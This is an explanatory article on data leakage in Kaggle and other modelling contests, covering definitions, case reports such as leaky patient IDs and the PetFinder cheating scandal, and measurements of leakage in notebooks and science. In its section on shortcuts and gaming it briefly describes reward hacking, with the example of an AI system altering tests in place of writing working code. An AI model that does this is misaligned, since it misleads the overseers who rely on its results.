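# Data leakage in Kaggle competitions and what it shows about shortcut learning

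## How Kaggle competitions work and what counts as a leak

Kaggle is a website that hosts machine learning contests, in which people fit computer models to data to make predictions. Anthony Goldbloom founded it in April 2010, Google bought it in 2017, and by April 2025 it had more than 23 million accounts. In a typical contest, many teams, sometimes thousands, use the same data to predict the same thing, such as which patients have cancer or which ad clicks are fraudulent, and the team with the best score wins.

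Some of the best scores in Kaggle competitions have come from an accidental clue in the data, such as an ID number, the order of the rows or the time when someone saved a file. Practitioners call this data leakage, or a leak. Leaks also spoil scientific studies and commercial projects, where they can easily go unnoticed. On Kaggle, by contrast, many people search the same files and discuss them publicly. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by Kaggle staff, reports a median of 1,400 forum messages per featured competition in a single year.

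### From the host's problem to the prize

The host of a contest, such as a company or a laboratory, describes what it wants to predict, picks a metric (the formula that turns predictions into a score) and supplies the data in two parts. Each record in the training set includes its target, the quantity to predict. The test set has the same kind of records, but competitors never see their targets. Competitors fit a model to the training set and then, depending on the contest, submit either a file of predictions for the test set or code, according to a handbook published by Packt. In a code contest, Kaggle can run the submission on its own machines without network access.

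Soon after each submission, the team gets a score on part of the test set and a place on the public leaderboard. The rest of the test set, usually selected at random according to Packt's *Snooping on the leaderboard*, is used for the private leaderboard, which decides the contest. Teams can make only a limited number of submissions a day, and two of them count at the end. According to Packt's *Developing Kaggle Notebooks*, a team can choose these two itself or default to the two with its best public scores.

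The private part guards against overfitting, which means fitting a model to the quirks of particular examples. A team that submitted hundreds of times could tune its predictions to the public answers by trial and error, but scoring on the private answers removes the reward for doing so. This defence seems to work well. Sculley and colleagues cite a 2019 study which found that public rankings on Kaggle were a remarkably good guide to private ones.

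After the deadline, the host pays the prize in exchange for a licence to use the winning entry. The host presumably wants a model that will work on new data, such as next year's patient records or next month's clicks. But it awards the prize by rank on the private leaderboard, and that rank stands even if the model later proves useless. In competitions without prize money, high ranks still count towards Kaggle's titles, the highest of which is Grandmaster. A team that finds a leak therefore has a strong incentive to use it, and so do its rivals. Sculley and colleagues write that teams will exploit, knowingly or not, anything that helps them on the leaderboard.

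Claudia Perlich, whose team won two medical contests in 2008 with the help of leaks, took a similar view in the Data Skeptic interview *Predictive Models on Random Data*. Perlich said that anything in a contest's data is fair game for whoever can find it, but added that a model for the host's actual use would have needed a different design.

Contest scores can still be informative. In the OpenVaccine contest, on how fast mRNA vaccines degrade, competitors improved on the best existing predictions by 25% in four weeks, and the hosts then confirmed that the solutions worked on much longer RNA sequences than any in the contest. Sculley and colleagues, who describe this case, also report that combining many submissions rarely beats the top-ranked ones. They take this as a sign that contests extract nearly all the signal in the data. If they are right, contests will tend to extract the signal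 from a leak as well.

### What makes information illegitimate

In *Medical Data Mining*, Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009) define leakage as predictive information about the target that enters through the collection, aggregation and preparation of the data. Their example is a model that predicts sickness from data that include the number of days each person took off work. The model finds that people with many days off are likely to be sick. This correlation is real and probably strong, but it doesn't help predict who will fall ill, because people take the days off after falling ill.

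Kaufman, Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2012), in *Leakage in data mining*, define leakage as the introduction of information about the target that should not be *legitimately* available to the modeller. Under this definition, whether information counts as a leak depends on what the model is for rather than where the information came from.

The same feature, with the same correlation to the target, can be a leak in one model and legitimate in another, depending on what the model is for. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) discusses a model that predicts high blood pressure using, among other inputs, whether the patient takes drugs for it. That input makes the task trivial, and the model doesn't help a doctor who wants to find undiagnosed patients. But an insurer who wanted to fill in missing diagnoses in old records could properly use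 the same input.

Causation is a better guide, though incomplete. Rosset and colleagues hold that causal associations are always legitimate, and that non-causal ones can be too if they are legitimately useful for prediction. For example, a forecaster may use a falling barometer even though it does not cause the storm. "Causal" has to mean here that the input influences the target. When days off are used to predict sickness, they are a leak because the target causes the input.

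### The time rule

For predictions about the future, Rosset and colleagues give a precise rule for avoiding leakage. Let x be everything the model receives about one case, and y the target. The model predicts y at time t(x), but y takes its value only later, at t(x) + Δt. For each past case (xᵢ, yᵢ) in the training data, every value in xᵢ must have been observed by t(xᵢ), and nothing that happened afterwards may have changed it.

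In the sickness model, if t(x) is 1 January and Δt is one year, the rule allows the use of days off during the previous year, which may well be useful, but not days off during the coming year.

The clause about later changes causes most of the problems, because organisations keep updating their databases. In a project at IBM, Rosset and colleagues wanted to predict which companies would buy a given IBM product in 2007. They added text from the companies' websites, which seemed to help a lot. But they had only the current websites, which often named IBM products the companies had already bought, such as Websphere. A model would associate the word "Websphere" with an interest in buying Websphere. The team deleted the obvious words by hand but conceded that subtler traces might remain.

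Perlich gave Data Skeptic another example, from research at Amazon. The aim was to find customers who might buy jewellery, based on their purchases in other categories. The model ranked people who had bought nothing else as the best prospects. Amazon's database held only people who had bought something, so a customer with no other purchases must have bought jewellery. The modeller can remove this artefact by using purchases up to a given date to predict later ones, but that requires dated purchases, not just lifetime totals for each customer.

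Software can enforce a time cutoff when records have timestamps. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026) sets out a protocol for predicting students' results from the logs of online course software. For a cutoff time t, the protocol reduces each data source S to {r in S : τ(r) ≤ t}, where τ(r) is the timestamp of record r. It does this before joining tables or computing totals, because a total computed from the full log would include later events. The program also tracks the latest timestamp among the records behind each group of features, and halts if it is later than t. The strict version drops any field whose timestamps cannot establish when the information became available, unless the modeller states an assumption about it.

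Many Kaggle problems do not involve predicting the future. When a model is used to detect cancer in a mammogram, the cancer is either present or absent before anyone takes the image, so y does not come after x. The modeller then has to ask what information the person with the image will have when they use the model.

### Learn-predict separation

The time rule governs what goes into each record. A further requirement, which Kaufman and colleagues call learn-predict separation, governs the learning procedure. Each example may contain only features that are legitimate for predicting its own target, and the training set as a whole may contain only material that is legitimate for predicting every target in the evaluation. Loosely, the modeller finishes learning before using the examples to be predicted.

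People break this rule most easily while preprocessing the data. Moscovich and Rosset (2019), in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, give the correct order. The modeller learns any transformation of the features from the training examples alone, fits the model to the transformed training examples, then applies the same transformation to the held-out examples and scores the model on them. To standardize a variable, for instance, one computes T̂(x) = (x − μ̂)/σ̂, with the mean μ̂ and standard deviation σ̂ taken from the training set, because values computed over the whole data set would depend on the held-out examples.

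Statisticians had long accepted this for steps that use the target, such as picking the features that correlate best with y. Steps that do not use the target were considered safer. A standard textbook, *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, allowed modellers to select the 1,000 most variable predictors before setting any examples aside. Moscovich and Rosset measured the bias in such cases as the average gap between the error on held-out examples and the error on truly new ones. They found that it could be large and could go in either direction, so a breach of the separation can make a model look worse as well as better. This is leakage in a looser sense than the sick days, because a feature's average is not itself information about y.

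### Why a good test score does not rule out a leak

Hidden test data, the usual safeguard against self-deception in machine learning, do not protect against most leaks. Suppose a host saves all the cancer patients' files in the morning and all the healthy patients' files in the afternoon, then splits them at random into a training set and a test set. The time a file was saved will separate the sick from the healthy in the training set and in both the public and private parts of the test set. A model that uses only this clue will have a perfect AUC of 1 on both leaderboards (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one). In a clinic, where files arrive in no such order, its AUC will be about 0.5, which is the same as guessing.

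The test set is designed on the assumption that its examples come from the same source as the training examples. Sculley and colleagues point out that every correlation in the training data therefore reappears in the test data with the same characteristics. This makes the test score a fair estimate of performance on future cases from that source, but it also means the score cannot distinguish a leak from a real pattern. Held-out data can reveal overfitting because the quirks of one set of examples are absent from another. A leak is usually present in both sets, so holding out data will not reveal it, as Perlich told Data Skeptic. The exceptions are contests whose test data come from elsewhere, for example because the host collects them after the deadline.

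### Three ways to look for leaks

Rosset and colleagues recommend three ways to detect leaks but do not fully trust any of them. They were not certain they had found every leak, even in the contests they won.

Exploratory data analysis is one way to find leaks. It means looking through the data with few preconceptions, noticing odd patterns and asking where they came from. This includes checking columns that nobody would think of as predictors. Perlich defended putting a patient ID into a model on similar grounds, arguing that the team could prove something was badly wrong with the data only by including it.

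Another way to detect leakage is to be suspicious of results that are too good. The modeller decides beforehand what a reasonable model should achieve and investigates anything far above or below it. For predicting the stock market, Perlich assumes something is wrong if the AUC is above 0.55. When a colleague's model gave about 5% of people a better than 90% chance of clicking on an advertisement, Perlich considered this impossible. Such ceilings have to come from knowledge of the subject. A mathematical result supports this by showing that no calculation on predictions and outcomes alone can distinguish a leaky model from a leak-free one if their predictions match in ranking accuracy and in calibration (how well stated probabilities agree with actual frequencies).

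Finally, the modeller can move early to conditions close to real use, for example by asking future users which data they will have when the model makes a prediction, or by running the model for a while and comparing its results with the earlier estimates. This is the most direct of the three checks, but Kaggle competitors have no opportunity to do it. They can still inspect the data and investigate high scores, but unlike a hospital's modeller, they gain by using any leak they find rather than removing it.

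### Leaks, shortcuts and gaming

Research on AI has its own vocabulary for success by the wrong route, and it differs mainly in who does the exploiting.

- *Shortcut learning* is a trained model's reliance on a cue that works on the benchmark (the standard test) but fails under the conditions that matter. The model does the exploiting, as a by-product of fitting its training data, and the people who built it may have no idea.
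- *Specification gaming* means meeting the literal objective without achieving what its author intended. The exploiter is whoever or whatever pursues the objective, which includes a human team that climbs a leaderboard with a leak.
- *Reward hacking* is specification gaming by an AI system that people train or judge by a score. The AI system does the exploiting, for instance when a program that should write working code alters the tests instead.

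A leak, by contrast, is a flaw in the data, and it can lead to any of these. If a team spots a revealing ID number and deliberately adds it to the model, that is specification gaming. If nobody notices and the model picks up the same information through another column, that is shortcut learning. Writers don't always use these terms strictly. *Refnd* (2026), a paper on preventing related records from appearing in both halves of a data set, attributes inflated scores to leakage and, almost immediately afterward, to shortcut learning. Rosset and colleagues worried most about unnoticed leaks, which they considered much more common in practice than deliberate use in a contest, and a possible cause of many failed projects.

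## Case reports: leaks that competitors found and used

### Patient IDs

One of the best documented leaks is older than Kaggle. In 2008, entrants in the KDD Cup, an annual data-mining contest, had to build models that could find breast cancer in mammograms. Siemens, that year's organiser, supplied training data on 1,712 patients, 118 of whom had cancer. Its software had marked 102,294 suspicious spots on the images and described each one with 117 numbers. Siemens did not explain what the numbers meant. The data also included each patient's ID number.

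Claudia Perlich's team, which won the contest, plotted the IDs against the diagnoses and found that they fell into separate ranges with very different cancer rates. Perlich, Melville and colleagues (2008), in *Breast Cancer Identification*, give these figures:

| Patient ID | Patients | With cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| 4,000,000 to 4,870,000 | 21 | 18 patients |
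| Above 4,870,000 | 1,023 | none |

The first and third ranges contained 16% of the patients but about 90% of the cancers. The same pattern held in the test data. The team guessed that Siemens had merged records from different institutions, perhaps a screening centre and a cancer hospital. The organisers later explained that they had combined data from different time periods to get more cancer cases.

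The ID helped much more in one of the contest's two tasks than in the other. The first task was to rank the suspicious spots. The score, which could be at most 0.1, measured how many cancer patients a model found while raising between 0.2 and 0.3 false alarms per image. When the team held back half of the training patients as a test, adding the ID range raised a simple model's score from 0.0834 to 0.0882, so it found about 88% of the cancer patients on average instead of 83%. Improvements unrelated to the leak added about as much again. The team won with 0.0933, against 0.089 for the runner-up.

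The second task was to list as many healthy patients as possible, and a single cancer patient on the list disqualified the entry. The team's models typically made their first mistake within about 200 patients without the ID, but at around 1,100 with it. The team submitted a list of 1,020 patients and won by a huge margin, which it attributed to the leak.

Siemens could not have fixed the problem just by deleting the IDs. Perlich and colleagues tried to predict a patient's ID range from the 117 image measurements, using only spots that were not cancerous so that the model could not guess the range from signs of cancer. The model identified the lowest range with an AUC of 0.865 and the highest with 0.75. The images therefore carried some trace of where or when they were taken, and any reasonable model could use it to infer how common cancer was in that patient's group. The team concluded that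 every entry had probably benefited, including those of competitors who never looked at the IDs, and that all the reported scores were likely too high.

Rosset and colleagues, writing about the same contest, argue that whether a model can properly use the ID depends on how patients were grouped. If patients were put in a group because they had cancer, which seems to have happened here, the ID reveals the answer. But if the groups were, say, regions with different cancer rates, a model meant for all of them could properly use that difference. Even then, they would rather give the model the region itself than a range of ID numbers.

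### Traces of deletion

The same team's other win that year, in a contest run by the operations research society INFORMS, depended on a clue the organisers had created while trying to prevent a leak. The task was to find the records of patients who had caught pneumonia in hospital. The diagnosis could appear in three of the four data tables, so the organisers deleted it from all three and left everything else in place.

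A patient whose only diagnosis was pneumonia now had a record with no diagnosis. Another field still marked the record as concerning a medical condition rather than, say, a bill. According to Rosset and colleagues, any test record with that mark and no diagnosis was certainly a pneumonia case. They estimate that the leak alone gave an AUC of 0.84. Their winning entry scored 0.88 and the runner-up 0.83, so using the leak alone would have beaten every other entry.

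A more worrying problem is that a model could easily use this leak without anyone knowing. The team's program ACORA automatically built features by combining the tables. It also reached 0.88 when the team did not give it the leak as a feature, probably because some of the features it built contained the same information. A competitor who had not noticed the leak could therefore have matched the winning score.

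A small change to a much simpler model had a similar effect. The team fitted a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs to estimate a probability, using the number of diagnoses in each record. When the team treated this count as a number, the estimated risk could only rise or fall steadily with each extra diagnosis, and the AUC was 0.80. When they treated it as a set of categories, the model could give "no diagnoses" a high weight of its own, and the AUC rose to 0.88. Rosset and colleagues say a modeller should have been suspicious of such a large gain from such a small change, and of the implication that patients with no diagnoses were at higher risk than patients with one.

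### Row order, file properties and backgrounds

In 2021 Breakthrough Listen, a project that searches for signs of alien technology, ran a Kaggle contest in which more than 750 teams built detectors for alien radio signals. Each example had six radio recordings, three with the telescope pointed at a star and three with it pointed elsewhere. A real signal from the star should appear only when the telescope is pointed at it. Since nobody has a confirmed alien signal to train on, the organisers added simulated ones to some of the recordings.

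The contest leaked twice. The organisers had processed the files in order of class, with and without a signal, and had not reset the timestamps. Sculley and colleagues write that competitors found it trivial to predict the answers from the timestamps. This was presumably the leak that forced a reset partway through the contest, which Croft recalls on behalf of the project in *The Robots are Coming* (2026). In *SETIまとめ* (2021), a Japanese slide deck about the contest, a user called start notes that the leak had made 100% accuracy possible. The organisers withdrew the data and issued a new version, which researchers still use. Imran trained the detector in *Missed Detections and False Alarms in a CNN Technosignature Detector* (2026) on it.

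After the relaunch, according to Croft, the winning team exploited subtleties in how the organisers had added the signals. It scored 0.968. The slides list second place at 0.812 and eighth at 0.799, so the winner led by 0.156, while only 0.013 separated second place from eighth. The organisers let this result stand.

Sculley and colleagues describe one artefact of this kind, though they do not say whether the winners used it. The organisers had tried to match the average and spread of the altered recordings to those of the untouched ones. But the code that added the signals stored numbers in 16 bits, while the original recordings used 32. The coarser 16-bit rounding left tiny differences in the average and spread that were enough to tell the two classes apart. Croft thinks the contest's mistakes were more instructive than its winning methods. Making simulated signals that would prepare a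 detector for real data turned out to be the hard part.

In two other contests that Sculley and colleagues describe, the order of the rows leaked information about the targets. The data for TalkingData's 2018 contest on advertising fraud had accidentally been sorted so that, among events with the same timestamp, the positive cases came after the negative ones. A row's position within its group therefore helped predict its target. In Predict AI Model Runtime (2023), teams had to rank running times in five separate collections of data. The organisers had shuffled two of these using the same seed, the starting number for a random number generator, so both were shuffled in the same way. Teams found that they could improve their scores by applying the order of one collection to the other. Sculley and colleagues do not say how much either leak improved scores.

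They also list clues from other contests, including an image's file size and shape, the model of the machine that took a medical scan, and a circle drawn around a worrying skin lesion. If a few cameras supply most of the pictures, a model can also learn which backgrounds go with which answer, and it will fail when the backgrounds change. This may have happened in the Nature Conservancy's fisheries monitoring contest, but the public record is thin. The AI Incident Database's *Individual Kaggle Competitors* has a one-sentence entry from 2017, which attributes the problem to overfitting to an unrepresentative validation set and does not mention repeated backgrounds.

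### Looking the answers up

Some competitors have found the hidden answers outside the contest. The IJCNN 2011 Social Network Challenge, an early Kaggle contest, gave teams a map of links between 1.1 million users of a social network, with names replaced by random numbers. Teams had to identify the real links among 8,960 others, half of which the organisers had made up. During the contest, forum users revealed that the network was the photo-sharing site Flickr.

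Narayanan, Shi and Rubinstein (2011), in *Link Prediction by De-anonymization*, explain how they won by working out who the users were. They downloaded a large part of Flickr's public network to compare with the competition's network. To find a few users they could identify with confidence, they took the 20 most popular users in each network and measured how much each pair's followers overlapped. The overlap between two groups of followers X and Y is |X ∩ Y| / √(|X|·|Y|), which is 1 if the groups are identical and 0 if they have nobody in common. A given pair of users should have about the same overlap in both networks, so the pattern of overlaps can be used to match users across them. In a blog post with the same title (2011), Narayanan describes finding the matches by staring at a page of these numbers for a couple of hours. The team identified ten users this way.

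A program then took an unidentified user in the contest data, checked which of that user's contacts it had already identified, and searched Flickr for someone with nearly the same contacts. It accepted a match if at least four identified contacts were in common, the overlap was at least 0.5, and the best candidate was at least 0.2 ahead of the next. Every match made further matches easier. This first stage matched about 120,000 users, and 99.3% of the matches that the team could later check were correct.

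After a second stage with looser rules, the team could look up 64.7% of the test links, with 95.2% accuracy. For the final entry, it kept only the more reliable matches and used a machine learning model for links it could not settle by lookup. It trained the model partly on test links it had already looked up. The final entry's AUC was 0.981, the best of 119 teams.

The runner-up was not far behind. Cukierski, Hamner and Yang, in *Graph-based Features for Supervised Link Prediction*, report an AUC of 0.9695, the best in the contest without identifying users. But they had found a clue of their own. Their model did worse on the leaderboard than in their own tests, by 0.03 to 0.04, and they traced the difference to the way the organisers had picked the test links. Users with a single connection hardly ever appeared in the made-up links, so if one turned up in the test set, the link was real.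 Cukierski and colleagues adjusted their training data accordingly, and their score improved. This pattern came from the construction of the test set and would not help anyone predict friendships on Flickr. (Cukierski later joined Kaggle's staff and is one of the authors of the paper by Sculley and colleagues.)

A published paper can also reveal answers. Before LANL's 2019 earthquake prediction contest, researchers had described its test data in a paper that included a graph and some summary statistics. Sculley and colleagues report that a few teams found the paper and used it to their advantage.

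PetFinder.my, a Malaysian pet adoption site, held a competition to predict how quickly animals would find a home, so that shelters could write more appealing profiles. A team called BestPetting won the $10,000 first prize with a score of 0.912 out of 1. Nine months later Benjamin Minixhofer, who had come sixth, found test answers hidden in the winners' code while helping the site put the winning models to use. The team had probably collected the answers from PetFinder.my or Kaggle, according to Vice's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal*. It had encoded them, hidden them behind functions with ordinary names such as "get_dict", and used them for only one pet in ten so that the score would not look impossible. Minixhofer calculated that without them the team would have scored about 0.43 and come around 100th.

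Kaggle disqualified the team and permanently banned Pavel Pleskov, a Grandmaster whom it considered the main culprit. He also lost his job at the software company H2O.ai. He apologized, promised to return the money, and said the real temptation had been Kaggle's ranking points.

### Skill, fair play or cheating

Nobody in these sources defends BestPetting. It is less clear whether competitors may use a leak that the organisers left in their own files, and some who did so have defended it as good work. Perlich and colleagues accept that the pattern in the patient IDs was useless for real diagnosis, but they call its discovery "an integral and important part of successful data analysis". They think too few people in their field still do exploratory data analysis.

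This seems right about finding leaks, but it is a weaker defence of using them. A team could report a leak to the organisers and leave it out of its model. Unless the organisers acted, however, the team would lose to any rival who had found the same leak and used it without reporting it. That lends some support to Perlich's view that anything in the data is fair game.

Narayanan and colleagues were more ambivalent about their own win. They wrote that they had gamed the contest and that doing so undermined its purpose of advancing machine learning. KDnuggets' *Defeating Machine Learning* (2011) also reported that the organisers had meant people to use machine learning. Looking up existing links doesn't help a website that wants to suggest new ones. The team said they wanted to draw attention to the risk, though Narayanan admitted in his post that the project was also fun and "too juicy to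 pass up". Once they were clearly in the lead, they told the organisers what they were doing and offered to withdraw. The organisers found the method acceptable and remarked on its novelty.

Both this team and BestPetting obtained test answers from outside the contest, but this team told the organisers before the contest ended, while BestPetting worked hard to hide it. That difference probably explains most of why they were treated differently, though the contests were years apart, had different hosts and may have had different rules. PetFinder.my also wanted a tool it could use, and its founder, Andy Koh, accused BestPetting of defrauding a contest meant to save animals' lives.

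A ban on outside data would settle some of these arguments, but it would be hard to enforce and would exclude data that can improve a model for legitimate reasons. Narayanan and colleagues considered requiring winners to hand over their code, as the Netflix Prize had done, but saw a loophole. A team that looked up the test answers could train an ordinary model on them, and the effect would be hard to spot among the model's many parameters. They expected cheats to use this to close a small gap with their rivals rather than to produce a whole entry. BestPetting used a cruder method, putting the answers in the code itself, and it still went unnoticed for nine months. Minixhofer proposed making all winning solutions public. Kaggle's rules at the time required an open-source licence but did not require anyone to publish the code.

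### Leaks that nobody reported

These cases are known because someone investigated and reported them. Perlich's team and Narayanan's team wrote papers about their own methods. The PetFinder fraud emerged because the site tried to use the winning model and one volunteer, by his own account the only one, kept working on it. Many contests never get such follow-up. A team that knowingly uses a leak has little reason to mention it, and a team whose model picks one up by accident, as ACORA did, doesn't know there is anything to report.

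A collection of cases therefore cannot show how common leaks are, or which kinds are most common. Clues that people can recognise on sight, such as ID ranges and timestamps, are probably overrepresented, because faint differences between scanners or hospitals are harder to notice and prove.

The cases are also a poor guide to how much a typical leak helps. People are more likely to write about dramatic leaks, and often the only available comparison is with the runner-up, who may have used the same leak or a different one. Even for a well-known leak, there may be no usable measurement of its effect. *A Data-Centric Perspective on Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Tabular Data* (2024) screened Kaggle contests for use as a benchmark and excluded three because the winners had relied on a leak that made fair evaluation impossible.

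## Surveys and measurements: how common leakage is and what it distorts

### Public and private scores

The best statistics on Kaggle contests are about overfitting rather than leakage. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 classification contests, in which a model sorts examples into categories. Each contest had at least 1,000 submissions. If teams had tuned their models to the public answers, their public scores should have been better than their private ones.

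Roelofs and colleagues found that public and private scores generally differed little. Among the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the average gap was within about two percentage points in all but five, and the private score was higher about as often as the public one. Of the five exceptions, one had not split its test data at random and the others had very small test sets, including one with recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues also checked the top 10% of submissions, where there was the most opportunity to overfit. In the four accuracy contests with the most submissions, one of which drew 35,000, the gap among these top entries was at most about one percentage point.

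Some teams do overfit. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that in a contest on detecting the Higgs boson, Lubos Motl's team led the public leaderboard after adjusting its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, then finished eighth. Roelofs and colleagues also left out contests that predict a number rather than a category, and for metrics other than accuracy they could not calculate how much of a gap was due to chance.

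None of this shows that the contests were free of leakage, because a leak usually raises both the public and private scores. If a leak adds *d* to both scores and overfitting adds *o* to the public score alone, *d* cancels out of the gap that Roelofs and colleagues measured, leaving only *o*.

Whitehill (2017) showed in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* that the scoring system can itself leak test answers through repeated score reports.

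### Leaks in public code

Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022), in *Data Leakage in Notebooks*, looked for leaks in code instead. They wrote a program that traces how data move through a notebook (a document that combines code with its results) without running it. They applied it to 107,603 machine learning notebooks from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found at least one of three problems in 29.6% of them:

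- In 18.5%, the author used the same data repeatedly to evaluate models and had no fresh data for a final test.
- In 12.3%, the author preprocessed the training and test data together.
- In 6.5%, the training data overlapped with the test data.

Yang and colleagues also analysed 670 notebooks from two popular Kaggle contests, on predicting Titanic survivors and house prices. About 56% had preprocessing leakage, and the rate was the same for the most upvoted notebooks as for the most recent. Many competitors join the training and test files before preprocessing. The program could not check for the other two problems because the answers were hidden. Yang and colleagues chose these contests partly because their data need a lot of preprocessing, so the rate for Kaggle as a whole may well be lower.

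In a sample of GitHub notebooks that the team also checked by hand, 40 of the program's 41 warnings were correct, but it missed 19 of 59 problems. The true rate on GitHub is therefore probably above 29.6%.

The effect of these leaks is harder to determine. Yang and colleagues give an example with purely random data, where no model can really do better than 50% accuracy. The code picks the 25 features out of 10,000 that best match the target before splitting the data, and it reports 76% accuracy. But when the team tried fixing real notebooks, the accuracy often hardly changed. They could not test this systematically because many public notebooks no longer run.

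The program also cannot detect when a patient ID or timestamp reveals the answer, because that requires knowing what the columns mean. The 56% figure therefore does not include the kind of leak that has decided Kaggle contests.

### How much each mistake inflates a score

Two recent papers measured the effects directly, by training models on the same data with and without a deliberate mistake. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, made 600 such comparisons on eight data sets. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, used 2,047 data sets, though not all of them for every mistake. The average changes in AUC were:

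| Mistake | Sharma | Roth |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling features with the help of the test data | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Replacing each category with its average target, test answers included | +0.024 | +0.021 |
| Selecting features with the help of the test data | +0.019 | +0.001 (+0.018 when features are numerous relative to examples) |
| Training on copies of some test examples | +0.015 | +0.013 to +0.026 |
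| Picking the best of ten models by test score | – | +0.040 |
| Splitting dated records at random, not by date | – | +0.023 |

Mistakes that expose the test answers inflate scores, but leaks from scaling, which involve only the test features, make almost no difference. Scaling is one of the most common sources of preprocessing leakage in the GitHub notebooks, so many of those leaks are probably harmless.

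The averages depend heavily on the set-up. In the second row, Sharma added a meaningless category with about five examples per value. With c examples per value, each example's answer makes up roughly 1/c of the average that replaces its category value, so smaller groups leak more. In a separate test with one type of model, the inflation was 0.059 with two examples per value and 0.006 with fifty.

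Roth's figure for picking the best of ten models compares that model with one picked at random, so some of the gain may be real. Roth estimates that luck accounts for about 90% of the gain on data sets of around 2,000 examples but only about 10% on those of 10,000. The last row is based on 14 data sets, and the effect was positive in only 57% of them.

A few hundredths of AUC can easily decide a contest. In the Flickr contest, the team that looked up its answers beat the runner-up by little more than 0.01. But neither paper covers leaks through IDs, timestamps or file properties in much detail. Roth used only one data set, of advertisement clicks, to test the effect of having the same ID in both the training and test data, and found that it inflated scores by 0.01. People remove the ID columns from most public benchmarks before uploading the data.

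Leakage also distorts comparisons between models. When Sharma copied test examples into the training data, AUC rose by 0.026 for random forests but only 0.007 for logistic regression. Roth found a similar pattern across six types of model. Flexible models can memorise individual examples, so a leak of this kind can make a complex model falsely appear better than a simple one.

### Published science

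Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, searched the literature on predicting civil wars and found 12 papers that tested their predictions on separate data and shared all their code and data. Four of the 12 contained leaks, and these were the only four that claimed complex models were much better than logistic regression.

Three of the four papers had mishandled imputation (filling in missing values). One imputed the training and test data together, and two wrongly reused a data set with imputed values. The fourth used inputs that were stand-ins for the target. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models' advantage disappeared in three papers and shrank from 0.14 AUC to 0.01 in the other. Sharma found that using test data in imputation made almost no difference, but tested only imputation with column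 medians. That result evidently doesn't extend to every kind of imputation.

Kapoor and Narayanan also collected reviews of errors from other fields. They found 22 papers reporting leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 studies in total. They sort the leaks into eight types, in three groups:

- *The training and test data are not properly separate.* The researchers have no test set, preprocess both sets together, select features using both, or have duplicates across the two.
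- *The model uses illegitimate features*, such as the blood-pressure drugs mentioned earlier. This group has no subtypes, because judging a feature takes knowledge of the subject.
- *The test set does not match the scientific claim.* It may contain data from before the training period, or records of the same patients as the training set (entity overlap), or a biased sample. One autism study left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

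Counting the biased sample as leakage broadens the usual meaning of the term, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge. Leaving out hard cases makes the test too easy, but it doesn't give the model any information about the answers.

The count had more than doubled, to 648 affected papers in 30 fields, by the May 2024 update of the project's website, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. Almost a quarter of these, 156, come from a single review of papers on law. The count also depends on how one interprets the reviews. In the 2022 preprint, Kapoor and Narayanan counted all 62 papers in a radiology review as affected, but the website lists only 16 of them.

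These totals do not show how common leakage is in science as a whole. People probably review a field when they already suspect a problem, and the share of affected papers ranges from 18 of 122 in one neuroimaging review to 15 of 15 in a review of research on family relations. Kapoor and Narayanan call their total a lower bound, partly because most reviewers read only the papers, not the code.

Their recommendations include borrowing from modelling contests, in which an impartial third party prepares the data and keeps the test set secret. This would help with the first group of leaks, though the Titanic and house-price notebooks show that competitors often have the test features and use them. It would do less for the other two groups, and in most of the Kaggle cases the leak came from the third party that prepared the data.

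### Designing leaks out of a contest

Hosts can do better than a random split by scoring models on data that does not yet exist when competitors build them. Sculley and colleagues recommend this based on more than a decade of Kaggle contests, and they describe several ways to do it.

In CAFA 5, a 2023 contest, 1,625 teams predicted protein functions that nobody had yet determined in a laboratory. The organisers scored the predictions months later, using newly published results, so nobody could look up or leak the answers during the contest.

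Competitors in the AI Mathematical Olympiad used language models trained on much of the internet, probably including many published contest problems. An international team of mathematicians therefore wrote new problems for the competition.

Other hosts collect the test data after the deadline. In the WSDM Cup, competitors predicted which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, and the organisers scored them on conversations that took place after submissions closed. In the Konwinski Prize, AI systems had to fix software problems reported on GitHub. The organisers froze the submitted systems for three months and then tested them on problems reported during that time.

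Kaggle usually combines such designs with the code-contest format, so that competitors never see the test data. Yang and colleagues consider a single final evaluation on hidden data the cleanest option. A hidden test set still becomes less reliable if organisers keep reporting scores on it. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026) cites the ARC Prize, a contest on abstract reasoning, which by 2024 had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. Its organisers acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

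New data stop competitors from looking up or memorising answers, but they don't remove flaws in how the host produces the data. If the organisers of the alien-signal contest had made a fresh test set with the same code, the rounding differences would have revealed the new answers too.

Organisers can also search their data for leaks before release. *tsdataleaks* (Talagala, 2024) presents software for forecasting contests, in which competitors get the earlier part of each time series and predict the rest. If a host has built one series partly out of pieces of another, the values to be predicted in the first may already be in the published part of the second. The software takes the last *h* published values of each series, slides them along every series one step at a time, and calculates the correlation at each position. A correlation of 1 or −1 means that one stretch is an exact copy of the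 other or a rescaled version, *y = mx + c*. The values after the match may then be the hidden answers.

Talagala ran the method on the yearly data from the M1 forecasting competition, with *h* = 6, and got seven matches. Only three would have helped a competitor, because a match is useful only if the other series continues past the matching stretch. The method is simple and takes little computation, but it finds only this kind of leak, and a host can hide a copied stretch from a search for perfect correlations by adding noise to it.

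### Are competitions the gold standard?

Sculley and colleagues go further and call AI competitions the "gold standard for empirical rigor" in testing generative AI. All eleven authors did this work at Kaggle, so they have an interest in that conclusion, but they also know more than most people about how contests go wrong.

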